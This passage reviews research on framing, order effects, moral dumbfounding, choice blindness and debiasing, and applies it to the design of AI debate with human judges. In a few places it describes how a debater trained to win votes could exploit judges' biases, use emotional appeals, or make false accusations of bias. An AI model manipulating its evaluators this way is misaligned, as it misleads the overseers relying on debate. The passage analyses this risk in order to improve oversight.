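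A difference between two groups can't show how many individuals would change their judgments, as McDonald and colleagues objected. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore gave the same people both versions of four kinds of moral framing. They concluded that the results strengthened the evidence that framing makes moral judgments unreliable.

Effects could also add up. If three independent features of a debate each had a 20% chance of changing a judge's answer, the chance that none would is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. Demaree-Cotton considers this possibility but notes that nobody had yet studied how such effects combine. It is also unclear whether everyone is unreliable a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are unreliable all the time. In *Reliable but not home free*, Andow adds that framing can change how strongly people hold a judgment without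 changing the judgment itself.

However, not every passing influence changes people's judgments. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) recalls that researchers used to cite both priming and framing effects as evidence that barely noticeable factors easily change people's judgments. In *priming*, exposure to something such as a word or smell is supposed to influence later behaviour. Priming research has since failed badly to replicate, while framing effects have replicated. These failures are a reason to doubt an early report that the smell of a cleaning product changed philosophers' moral judgments, but they don't weaken the evidence that order and wording affect judgments.

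Demaree-Cotton's defence also sets a lower standard than training needs. A person may be justified in trusting a judgment that has an 80% chance of staying the same when the order changes. But if the order of examples decides the votes of one judge in five, a debater that learns to exploit it can win many debates it would otherwise have lost.

### Asking the same people again

People don't always give the same answer twice, even when the order and wording stay the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five. They asked again six to eight days later, keeping the cases in the same order but changing the characters' names.

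The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, the same as in an earlier experiment by Erik Helzer and colleagues. On average, 49% of ratings changed. Most changed only in degree, but 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, meaning the participant switched between judging that the agent should act and judging that the agent shouldn't. These reversals ranged from 8% of ratings for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least stable. More than half of participants (54%) reversed at least one of their six judgments, so the reversals did not come from a small group of erratic people.

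Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about these dilemmas were about as stable as responses to two questionnaires about more general moral statements, even though the dilemmas are deliberately difficult.

Changing one's mind for a good reason would be a success for reflection, so Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong brought 241 of the participants back after another week to see whether the changes had lasted, as they should have if an argument had caused them. Instead, people who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions were more likely to reverse it again. Only 16% of participants said that thought or discussion had changed their mind about any dilemma, and they accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two sessions. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse their judgments.

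Much of the change may therefore be noise. Suppose each rating consists of a stable opinion plus an independent random error. A correlation of 0.66 implies that stable differences between people account for about two thirds of the variation in the ratings, and noise for the remaining third. This calculation doesn't show where the noise comes from. Some participants may have clicked carelessly or used the scale differently the second time. Others may really have held a different opinion for a few days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong accept that real-life judgments could be steadier than these ratings suggest.

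Noise of this kind averages out over many judgments, but it can mislead researchers measuring order effects. If they reversed the speakers a week later and 20% of judges changed sides, they could not attribute every change to order, since 14% might have changed anyway. They would need a comparison group that heard the same debate in the same order twice. Such checks are rare in related work. According to *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, researchers who survey people's moral preferences to set goals for AI systems almost always ask only once.

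### Longer reflection

Fifteen seconds is a short delay, and even people in the reflective group typically spent less than two minutes on a case. Nobody asked them to review both cases, compare their answers, discuss them with someone who disagreed, or revise them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong followed people for weeks but didn't ask them to reflect between sessions. A supporter of the single-verdict view can therefore say that neither experiment tested ideal reflection.

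The philosophers had, however, been reflecting for years before the experiment. If that reflection had given them settled answers to these cases, a short questionnaire shouldn't have changed them. This doesn't rule out the single-verdict view, because a person may have thought about the trolley problem for years without ever checking whether order affected her own opinions. One of Schwitzgebel's readers suggested telling philosophers about the effect and letting them reconsider. Schwitzgebel thought this might reduce the effect, but could also increase it by making people more anxious to appear consistent.

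Order may also have influenced a whole field. In 2008, Michael Otsuka discussed a version of the trolley problem in which the sidetrack loops back towards the five people, so that the boxcar stops only because it hits the one person. Many philosophers think it is permissible to divert the boxcar in such cases. Otsuka wondered whether they would think so if they hadn't first encountered the loop alongside the ordinary switch case. He showed a class of undergraduates the pushing case and then a looping case of his own, before they had seen the switch case. Most of those who gave an opinion thought it wrong to kill the one person in either case.

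A show of hands is weak evidence, but an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues found a similar effect. Of the people who read the push case before the loop case, 56% said that diverting the boxcar was not permissible, compared with 34% of those who read the switch case first. If order affected philosophers in the same way, decades of argument may have built on a starting point that partly depended on the order in which the cases were published.

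Schwitzgebel and Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem to see whether authors who presented the cases in different orders reached different conclusions. They found no strong relationship. This slightly supports the idea that long reflection removes order effects, but authors can choose the order after making up their minds, and it may differ from the order in which they first encountered the cases.

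## Whether people's stated reasons support their moral judgments

Suppose the resident opposes the driving charge because she thinks it will close local shops, and then learns that it won't. If her judgment depended on that reason, she should drop her opposition or find that she had another reason for it. *Moral dumbfounding* is keeping a moral judgment without being able to give a reason for it. If it is common, a debater could refute every reason a judge gives for her view without changing the view.

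### The original interviews

In *Moral dumbfounding*, Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported interviews in which about 30 students at the University of Virginia judged three stories. In one, a man must steal to save the life of someone he loves. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats flesh from a donated body. In the third, Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister, have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again, and feel closer for keeping the secret. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the researchers also asked the students to drink juice after a sterilised cockroach had been dipped in it, and to sign a paper giving the experimenter their soul after death.

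The researchers wrote the stories about cannibalism and incest so that nobody came to harm. An interviewer then played devil's advocate. If a student mentioned birth defects, he could point out that Julie and Mark, the siblings in the incest story, had used contraception. If she said they would suffer emotionally, he could reply that they hadn't. At first, 20% of students said that what the siblings did was OK. By the end 32% did, so 68% still objected. Many said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong." Haidt told Sommers (2005) that some students seemed flustered when they couldn't explain their judgment, while others were "comfortably dumbfounded" and said so with complete poise. Students defended their judgments better when they discussed a story about a theft, in which two people's interests conflicted.

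The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used these interviews to support his *social intuitionist model*, which he set out in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* (2001). On this model, a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgment, and reasoning comes afterwards to justify it. The model became one of the most influential in moral psychology.

The interviews were weak evidence for it. They appeared only as a departmental report at Lund University and never went through peer review. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, points out that Björklund and colleagues didn't report how many students they classified as dumbfounded. The 68% includes every student who still objected, whether or not they had run out of reasons. In a 2001 study of eight stories, Haidt and Matthew Hersh found rates of dumbfounding from 7% to 60%, depending on the story and on people's politics.

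### Whether people believed the story

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that most people who object to the story have reasons, but the interviewer talks them out of mentioning those reasons. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The students found it believable that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average), but doubted that the relationship would be unharmed (25) or that the pair and people close to them would suffer no bad consequences (20).

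Next, 28 students went through an interview like the original, and 21 of them objected to what Julie and Mark did. Nineteen of these heard a counterargument, which ended with the claim that no harm had occurred or would occur. None changed their judgment. But the students who objected went from giving an average of two reasons to almost none, and 15 of them chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong.

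These students counted as dumbfounded under the original standard. Yet all 21 then said they couldn't believe that there would be no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all agreed that they shouldn't have withdrawn their reasons. Most said they had felt pressure to withdraw them, or had assumed they had to answer as if harm were impossible.

In a third experiment, Royzman and colleagues counted people as dumbfounded only if they believed the act was harmless, thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only when it harms someone, and objected anyway. Of 53 students, 14 met the first two conditions, and four of those 14 objected. The researchers interviewed all four. One withdrew her objection, one gave up her principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one dumbfounded student, about 2% of the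 53.

This figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the experiment can show, because the other 39 students held beliefs that ruled out counting them as dumbfounded from the start. One in 14 is a fairer rate, and it was four in 14 before the interviews, though neither fraction is precise with so few people. A philosophy lecturer also objects, in the course notes *Moral Dumbfounding*, that Björklund and colleagues had predicted more dumbfounding for harmless taboos than for stories that involve harm. Royzman and colleagues couldn't test that prediction because they used only one story. The second experiment is more persuasive because it shows that someone can say she has no reason while still believing something that would be a good reason.

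### How the rate depends on the definition

McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2020), in *Reasons or rationalizations*, replied that a person can agree with a reason that had nothing to do with her judgment. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend then mentions that a surfing competition will make the place crowded, and Pat heartily agrees with this reason not to swim, although it isn't why he said no.

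They therefore proposed two further requirements. A person must state the reason herself, before anyone suggests it, and she must apply it consistently in other situations. They tested these requirements in three experiments on the Julie and Mark story, with 110, 111 and 502 people. Participants judged the behaviour, explained their judgment in their own words, and read counterarguments on a screen. They then chose one of three answers: there was nothing wrong with the behaviour, it was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason, or it was wrong and they could give a reason.

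McHugh and colleagues considered the same two reasons as Royzman and colleagues. The harm reason is that the act might have bad consequences, and the norm reason is that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. To check for consistency, McHugh and colleagues also asked people in the last two experiments about risky activities in general, boxing, and contact sports such as rugby. The table shows how many of the 502 people in the third experiment count as dumbfounded under different definitions.

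| Who counts as dumbfounded | People | Share of all 502 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who couldn't think of a reason, or who offered only an assertion such as "it's just wrong" | 138 | 27% |
| Anyone who couldn't think of a reason | 88 | 18% |
| The same, except people who stated and agreed with the norm reason, or who stated, agreed with and consistently applied the harm reason | 69 | 14% |
| The same, except people who stated and agreed with either reason | 52 | 10% |
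| The same, except people who agreed with either reason | 9 | 2% |

The last row uses Royzman and colleagues' rule and gives almost the same rate as they reported. McHugh and colleagues have a good argument against that rule. Of the 125 people who said nothing was wrong with the behaviour, 53% had agreed with at least one reason for condemning it. So agreeing with a reason is poor evidence that the reason produced a person's judgment.

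The consistency test, by contrast, is too demanding. In the second experiment, only one person in 111 stated the harm reason, agreed with it and applied it across all the questions. Someone could worry about damage to a family without objecting to boxing, because boxers expect to be hit. McHugh and colleagues accept that people may follow narrower principles about harm. The 10% in the fourth row is probably the most defensible estimate for this story, though it still includes people who had a reason but couldn't put it into words.

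Rates from other samples are similar. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), which covers earlier experiments by the same group, people interviewed face to face admitted having no reason in 17% of responses and gave bare assertions in another 9%. On a computer, with no interviewer pressing them to cooperate, 20% of college participants and 16% of an online sample admitted having no reason. McHugh (2023) also found dumbfounding among 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa.

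### Reasons that people struggle to state

Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, suggest that people can object to what Julie and Mark did because it was risky. The interviewer's reminders that nothing went wrong don't answer this objection. Most people likewise condemn a drunk driver who gets home safely, because he might have killed someone.

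Across six stories about taboos, people who thought harm had been more likely also judged the behaviour more wrong. To test whether beliefs about harm affect judgments of wrongness, Stanley and colleagues randomly assigned 636 people to read one of two stories and then a list of three ways events could have gone differently. Each person's list was either harmful, with outcomes such as a pregnancy, or neutral, with outcomes such as a holiday in Switzerland. On a seven-point scale, the harmful list raised the average rating of wrongness from 4.57 to 5.04 for a version in which Julie and Mark are cousins, and from 6.11 to 6.46 for the cannibalism story.

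People's judgments did respond to a reason, but not by much. Most of the condemnation was there without the list. In the experiment that measured both disgust and risk for these two stories, disgust correlated more strongly with wrongness than risk did. Stanley and colleagues also only added a reason to condemn the behaviour. Nobody took the risk away to see whether people would stop condemning it, which is closer to what a debater does when refuting a judge's reason.

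Another approach is to make reasons harder to find by giving people a second task, such as remembering a string of letters, that takes up some of their attention. This is called *cognitive load*. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (2023) reports a preregistered experiment with 1,686 people. Those under load gave fewer reasons and were more often dumbfounded, but they did not change their judgments. The effect may be small, since McHugh (2018) found that load reduced reason-giving in only two of four earlier experiments.

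Haidt's model easily explains this result because it treats making a judgment and finding a reason for it as separate processes. But people could also have made the judgment for good reasons years earlier and kept it after forgetting them. They could still reasonably rely on it, just as someone can rely on a theorem without being able to reconstruct the proof under time pressure.

Many people may never have learned any reasons for taboos. In 2016 a committee of the Scottish Parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, without discussing its content. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* uses this case to illustrate how people learn that such behaviour is wrong by seeing others condemn it and change the subject. People who disagree about the driving charge, however, have usually had to explain themselves. We should therefore expect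 less dumbfounding about policy than about Julie and Mark, although none of these experiments tested this.

### Defending answers they never gave

People can also give plenty of reasons for a view they don't hold. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a Swedish park to rate, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed with 12 moral statements. Some rated general principles, and others rated current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. When they turned back to the first page, a hidden strip of paper had peeled away and reversed two of the statements. A person who had agreed that such surveillance should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers asked her to read the statement aloud and explain her answer.

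People failed to correct about half of the reversals, even though Hall and colleagues counted anyone who later claimed to have noticed something odd as having detected the change. 69% of participants accepted at least one reversed statement, and according to Scientific American, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Psychologists call this failure to notice a reversal *choice blindness*.

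Carelessness or weak opinions probably explain some of the missed reversals. The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more often they noticed its reversal. But they missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen a 1 or a 9, and people who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than others.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether people who briefly accept a false answer as their own return to their old opinion afterward. At Lund University, 140 participants marked their opinions on health care, education and the environment on a tablet. The software then moved two of each participant's answers to the other side of the scale before the participant reviewed them with an experimenter. One group only had to confirm where their marks were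 and what they meant, while the other also had to explain each answer. Everyone rated the same issues again a few minutes later and about a week later.

Participants corrected half of the changes. Opinions shifted in both groups and the shift lasted at least a week, but it was considerably larger among those who had explained the false answers. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the changes, but those more involved in politics did not.

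This is some of the most direct evidence that reflection is path dependent. A person who was misled about her earlier answer began reasoning from the false one, and the reasons she gave then helped to keep her at that position. Some philosophers may have done something similar when they endorsed principles that fitted the order in which they had read the trolley cases. The same could happen to the resident without her being deceived. If she leaves the public meeting leaning towards the doctor and spends the week explaining her position to neighbours, she may hold it more firmly by the weekend without having learned anything new.

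The effect has limits. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. People there were less confident about reversed answers even when they didn't notice the reversal, which suggests that they retained some trace of the original opinion. In the two experiments in *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% and 41% of the changes. Strandberg and colleagues followed people for only a week, during which nobody gave them the best case for their original view.

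### Arguments that change judgments

The best-known evidence on the other side uses the same story about Julie and Mark. In a 2012 experiment by Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene, people read either a strong or a weak argument that the pair had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because inbreeding causes birth defects, so the disgust gives no reason to condemn a couple who can't conceive. The weak one was that their act increased the amount of love in the world. Some people could answer straight away, and others had to think first.

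The strong argument persuaded more people than the weak one, but only when they had been made to think. If people had reacted only to the story, or to hearing any defence of it, the quality of the argument should have made no difference. The experiment also suggests one reason Björklund and colleagues' students were so hard to persuade. Their interviewer rebutted their reasons but didn't explain why the story might feel wrong even if it wasn't. Rawls had this kind of explanation in mind when he described how people come to distrust a judgment.

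Paxton and colleagues compared groups, so their result doesn't show how many individuals would have changed their minds. When researchers asked the same people before and after, few changed their minds. In McHugh and colleagues' largest experiment, 379 people first judged the behaviour wrong. After the counterarguments, 27 of them (7%) had changed their judgment, 22 to neutral and five to approval. In the previous experiment, 15% changed theirs.

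Stanley and colleagues describe experiments from 2018 in which people chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then evaluated reasons for and against their choice. Participants rarely changed their minds, and their biased evaluation of the reasons tended to make them more confident in their choice. *Moral judgment as information processing* says that people's moral judgments can also bias their view of whether a procedure was fair, so a judge who dislikes an answer might think worse of the debate that supported it.

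On the other hand, Stanley and colleagues cite 2015 work by Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel in which many people changed a moral judgment after being reminded that they agreed with a relevant principle. In 2016 David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that a ten-minute doorstep conversation could change people's attitudes towards transgender people. The canvassers asked people to take another person's perspective, so the result shows that moral attitudes can change, but not that refutation changes them.

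Together, the experiments suggest that a person's first judgment affects which reasons she notices and how good she thinks they are. They don't support the stronger claim that moral reasons have no effect on her judgments. An argument is more likely to change her mind if it gives her a new way to understand her reaction and she has time to think about it.

### Refuting a judge's reasons in a debate

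A debater rewarded only for votes will refute the judge's reasons as long as that wins votes. Suppose the resident says she opposes the charge because it will close shops, accepts good evidence that it won't, and still opposes it. The debater defending the charge would then do better to describe a child struggling to breathe than to refute more of her reasons. Irving and colleagues hope that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Even if they are right, that protects the resident only if she changes her vote when she accepts a refutation.

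Her vote might also stay the same because she has a better reason that she hasn't mentioned. Perhaps she doubts the council's promise to keep the charge at £10. A debater that is good at predicting her could raise this doubt, and the two sides could then argue about what really worries her. But the choice-blindness experiments suggest it would be hard to tell whether the debater had found her reason or supplied it. If a debater told her that she had been worried about the promise all along, she might agree, defend the idea fluently and start to believe it, even if it hadn't worried her before.

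If a developer asks judges to explain their verdicts in writing, a clear explanation is also weak evidence that a judge followed the arguments. Many of the people in Hall and colleagues' experiment could have given one while defending the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

It also matters when a judge is asked for her reasons. Explaining her leaning after the first speech commits her more deeply than only giving a number, and Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that the second speaker would then find her harder to move. The Yale researchers saw similar resistance in people who wrote for publication, but Strandberg and colleagues' participants shifted after speaking to a single experimenter, so the effect may not require an audience.

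Dumbfounding raises a different problem for training only on verdicts that stay the same when the arguments are reordered. A judge who ignores the arguments will reach the same verdict in every order, so her verdict would pass this test, and training would reward whichever debater defended what she already thought. To detect this, researchers could vary the quality of the arguments, as Paxton and colleagues did, as well as their order. If a judge gives the same verdict when one side's best argument is replaced with a silly one, the stability of her verdict is weak evidence of what she would conclude after reflection.

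## Which procedures reduce order and framing effects

The simplest way to deal with a biased judge is to tell her to be fair, but this doesn't seem to work.

### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, compared a general instruction to be fair with a more specific one in two experiments with 150 people. In the first, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. People given no special instructions found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and the two sides moved further apart. The same happened with people told to be as objective and unbiased as possible. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves whether they would have rated each study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group did not favour the study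 on their own side, and the two sides did not move further apart.

Considering the opposite also reduced bias in the second experiment, in which people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality. In the first experiment, it kept the two sides' views on the death penalty from moving further apart but didn't bring them into agreement.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, tried a similar method to reduce anchoring. An experimenter took a dented ten-year-old Opel to 60 German mechanics and car dealers and asked what it was worth. He told some of them that he thought it should sell for 2,800 marks and others that it should sell for 5,000. He also told half of the experts that a friend thought his figure was too low (or too high, if he had said 5,000), and asked them for arguments against his figure.

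| Average estimate, in marks | After hearing 2,800 | After hearing 5,000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request for arguments | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 |
| Arguments against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 |

Giving arguments closed two thirds of the gap between the two groups' averages, but did not clearly bring them closer to the right answer. Both averages were now below 3,300 marks, the price an independent expert thought a dealer would pay for the car.

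The friend's remark may explain part of the effect. It hinted at which way to adjust, and it may have made the mechanics more willing to contradict a customer. To rule out politeness as an explanation, Mussweiler and colleagues ran a second experiment, in which 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, including Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election. The students first compared each chance with 20% or 80%, figures that the researchers said came from a random device. Some then listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it wouldn't, and the rest listed none.

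The arguments moved estimates in the direction they pointed, whichever number the students had seen. Students who argued against the 80% figure even gave lower estimates, on average, than those who argued against the 20% figure, the reverse of anchoring. With only about ten students in each group, this reversal could be chance. But it shows a weakness of the method, which counters the anchor by moving estimates the other way, with no guarantee that the two shifts will be the same size.

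Asking people for more arguments against a view doesn't necessarily reduce bias more. In 2002 Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker studied *hindsight bias*, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was after learning its outcome. They told people how a nineteenth-century war had ended and asked for either two or ten ways it could have turned out differently. People who had to list ten became more convinced that the real outcome had been likely all along. They seem to have concluded that the alternatives were far-fetched because they were hard to think of. Journals later retracted some of Sanna's other papers, so this result needs independent replication.

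Asking for two reasons seems safer. In *Designing to Debias* (2020), Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues surveyed 1,221 public managers and employees in the United Kingdom online. After seeing a high or low number, participants either rated an employee's performance or set a limit on how many days staff could take to answer emails from the public. Asking them for two reasons why the number was inappropriate reduced its influence, although an exploratory analysis suggested that the benefit depended on the context.

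Larger reviews also support using the method against anchoring. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which was still large after they corrected for publication bias. Effects were smaller in experiments that used a debiasing procedure and in those that paid people for accuracy, but these experiments may also have differed in other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* avoided this problem by randomly varying these features in a preregistered test with 1,968 people. Debiasing still reduced anchoring, but payment had little or no effect.

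The metastudy also casts doubt on Mussweiler and colleagues' explanation of why considering the opposite works. They thought that an anchor brings to mind facts consistent with it, and that arguing against the anchor brings to mind the facts it left out. The metastudy's results fit this theory less well than the older idea that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. Without a settled explanation of how the method reduces the influence of a number, it is hard to predict whether it would reduce the influence of a speech. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite evidence that it can reduce framing effects, but none of the experiments described here tested whether it reduces the effect of the order of two opposing speeches.

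### Expecting to explain the verdict

Research on accountability, which here means expecting to justify a judgment to someone else, deals with order more directly. In 1983 Philip Tetlock gave people the evidence from a criminal case and varied whether the evidence against the defendant came first or last. Some people knew before reading that they would have to justify their verdict, some learned this only after reading, and some never had to justify it. The last two groups gave more weight to what they had read first. The people who knew in advance showed no primacy effect, and they remembered the evidence better.

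Timing also mattered in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task* (Tetlock and Kim, 1987), where people read a stranger's answers to 16 items from a personality test and predicted his other answers. Accountability helped only if people knew before seeing the answers that they would have to justify their predictions.

Extra effort alone can't easily explain these results, because Haugtvedt and Wegener found that people who thought harder about two opposing messages showed more primacy. A better explanation is that someone who expects questions from an unknown audience tries to anticipate objections from either side as she reads. If she learns about the audience only afterwards, she already has an opinion and is more likely to look for ways to defend it.

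Accountability can also remove recency effects. In *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability* (1993), Kennedy found that it eliminated recency among business students. Professional auditors showed no recency even without it, perhaps because they were already used to justifying their conclusions at work. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* reports an experiment modelled on Tetlock's. Regulators and students judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Regulators who expected to explain themselves took longer, recalled the information more accurately and showed no recency effect.

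Research on recency in auditors has had mixed results. Ashton and Kennedy (2002), in *Eliminating Recency with Self-Review*, found recency when staff auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. A short review of their own work removed the effect.

Kennedy also found that accountability did not reduce the *curse of knowledge*, the difficulty of setting aside what you know when you predict what a less informed person would think. Kennedy argues that accountability can correct mistakes caused by too little effort, but not mistakes caused by what a person knows or remembers. An order effect could be either kind of mistake. If the resident only forgot part of the doctor's speech, trying harder would help. If the speech changed what she thinks the driving charge is about, she might work very hard on the shopkeeper's case and still see it in the doctor's terms.

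According to Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock (1999), accountability is likely to help when a person learns, before forming an opinion, that she will have to explain it to an audience whose views she doesn't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how she reached her conclusion than about what she concluded.

Accountability does little when people lack the knowledge to do better, such as a rule of statistics they never learned. It can also make judgment worse. People who know what the audience thinks tend to move towards that view, so the resident would be a poor judge if she expected to explain herself to the councillor who had proposed the charge. People who have already committed to a position tend to defend it. Others give weight to irrelevant details to avoid seeming to have ignored anything, or choose whichever option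 is easiest to defend. Nagtegaal and colleagues cite an experiment by Julian Christensen in which asking politicians to justify their decisions made those decisions less informed. One researcher on accountability said in The Atlantic that most forms of it "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

A developer could tell judges before a debate that they will have to explain their verdict to someone whose opinion they don't know. It would be better to ask for the explanation only at the end, because explaining a position strengthened people's attachment to it in Strandberg and colleagues' experiments. A remaining danger is that some good reasons are hard to put into words. The resident could quote a figure for hospital admissions to defend the charge, but she might struggle to explain how much it matters that the cleaner can't get home.

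### Warnings and training

Warnings are easy to give, but the evidence on them is discouraging. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments from 1996 by Timothy Wilson and others, in which telling people that an anchor might distort their answers, and in which direction, did not reduce its effect. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of earlier anchoring experiments, with 657 people in all, that produced no evidence that a warning reduced anchoring, whether people came up with the starting number themselves or the experimenter supplied it. Luchins's warning about first impressions overcorrected, making the later information more influential than the earlier.

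Listing two reasons against a current view has worked better than a warning about bias, perhaps because it doesn't require the resident to estimate how far the bias has moved her.

Training can give people practice, which a warning does not, but it did not remove recency in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993). Recent results for other biases are somewhat better. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. In the 41 trials whose results could be combined, training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, about 60% of trained students would do better than the average untrained student. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of flaws in its design or reporting,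 and it is uncertain whether the benefits last outside the classroom.

Training may also help experienced professionals. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 118 master's students and 71 analysts who assess risks such as floods and terrorism for a European government. It included a 40-minute session that explained common biases and used a group exercise based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Afterwards, both groups showed less *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. This held for questions inside and outside the analysts' field, although neither group was free of the bias.

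Everyone in the experiment received the training, so some of the improvement may have come from answering similar questions twice. Both before and after the session, participants tended to consider themselves less biased than the average person, and their self-assessments were unrelated to their actual bias. So a trained judge who feels sure that the speaking order hasn't affected her may be wrong.

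### Seeing both descriptions and comparing the options

A developer could change what a judge sees instead of trying to change how she thinks. In a review for the *Journal of Management*, Fasolo and colleagues call the first approach *choice architecture* and the second *debiasing*.

An obvious way to reduce framing effects is to show people both descriptions of an option together. In 2001 James Druckman gave some people a version of the disease problem that stated both how many would live and how many would die. Their choices fell between those of the two groups who read only one description. Showing both descriptions therefore gives some protection against a one-sided leaflet, but DeKay found that a framing effect can persist even when every description is complete. One description also has to come first, so an order effect could replace the framing effect.

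*Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* reviewed 87 studies, 14 of which tried to reduce framing effects. Across all the biases, 60 interventions were at least partly successful. This is encouraging, but a debater can still exploit any bias that remains after a partly successful intervention.

Another version is *joint evaluation*, in which people judge two options side by side rather than one at a time. In 1998 Christopher Hsee reported that people shown only one serving of ice cream would pay more for seven ounces overflowing a small cup than for eight ounces in a partly empty large cup. People who saw both servings preferred the larger amount. Without a comparison, people can easily see that a cup isn't full but have trouble judging how much eight ounces is.

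Researchers repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people and presented the results in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. In all three, people preferred the smaller option when the options were evaluated separately, with effects from 0.32 to 0.99 standard deviations. There was weaker evidence that showing people both options corrects this mistake by leading them to prefer the larger one.

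Joint evaluation could help the resident interpret an unfamiliar number. If she sees the £10 charge beside the price of a day's parking and a return bus fare, she can judge whether £10 is a lot. But someone has to choose the comparisons, and showing her a £25 charge from another city would make £10 look modest.

Joint evaluation doesn't determine which of two conflicting moral judgments a person should keep. Many people accept using a switch to divert a boxcar when they consider that case alone, then reject it after reading about pushing someone into the boxcar's path. Showing everyone both cases at once would remove the difference between people who saw them in different orders, but it wouldn't resolve whether the push case should affect their view of the switch case.

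### Whether a debater can correct the judge

Irving and Askell thought debate might become less biased if judges correct a bias once someone points it out. Suppose the shopkeeper tells the resident that she is considering a high charge only because the doctor mentioned £25. This is a warning, and warnings about anchors have mostly failed. The shopkeeper would probably do better to explain why £25 is too high, since arguments changed people's estimates in the experiments. But those people had to think of the arguments themselves, and the resident might give less weight to the same arguments from someone trying to win her vote.

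A debater can also accuse a judge of a bias she doesn't have. The doctor might tell the resident, "You agree with the shopkeeper only because he spoke last." If the resident actually agrees because small shops can't absorb higher delivery costs, correcting for the supposed bias would make her judgment worse. Mussweiler and colleagues warn that considering the opposite can have this result when the suspected influence isn't real. A debater trained to win has reason to make the accusation whenever it gains votes, even if it's false, and the resident can't tell whether it's true by asking herself whether she feels biased.

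It would be safer for the developer to instruct every judge to write down two reasons against the verdict she is leaning towards before she votes. This treats both sides alike, and nobody has to decide whether a particular judge is biased. The instruction would still sometimes push a judge away from the right answer, so a developer should test it before relying on it. One group of judges could receive the instruction, another could hear a debater point out the bias, and a third could receive no help. Some of the debaters' accusations should be false, to test whether the remedy makes judges abandon good reasons.

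The table compares the remedies but omits three. Asking people to pause and reflect did not reduce order effects in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment. Having people judge only once, at the end, reduced recency effects in mock trials. Averaging verdicts over both speaking orders corrects the scores without changing how anyone judges.

| Remedy | Effect it reduced | Strength of the evidence | Use in a judge's instructions |
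|---|---|---|---|
| Telling people to be fair | None | Two experiments, neither on order or framing | Easy to add, but unlikely to help |
| Considering the opposite | Much of the anchoring effect, and biased reading of evidence | Good for anchoring, limited for framing, untested here for speaking order | Yes: ask for two reasons against the current leaning |
| Expecting to explain the verdict | Primacy and recency | Moderate, mostly from factual tasks, and it can backfire | Yes: tell judges before the debate, and don't reveal what the audience thinks |
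| Reviewing one's own judgment | Recency among staff auditors | One experiment | Yes: add a review before the vote |
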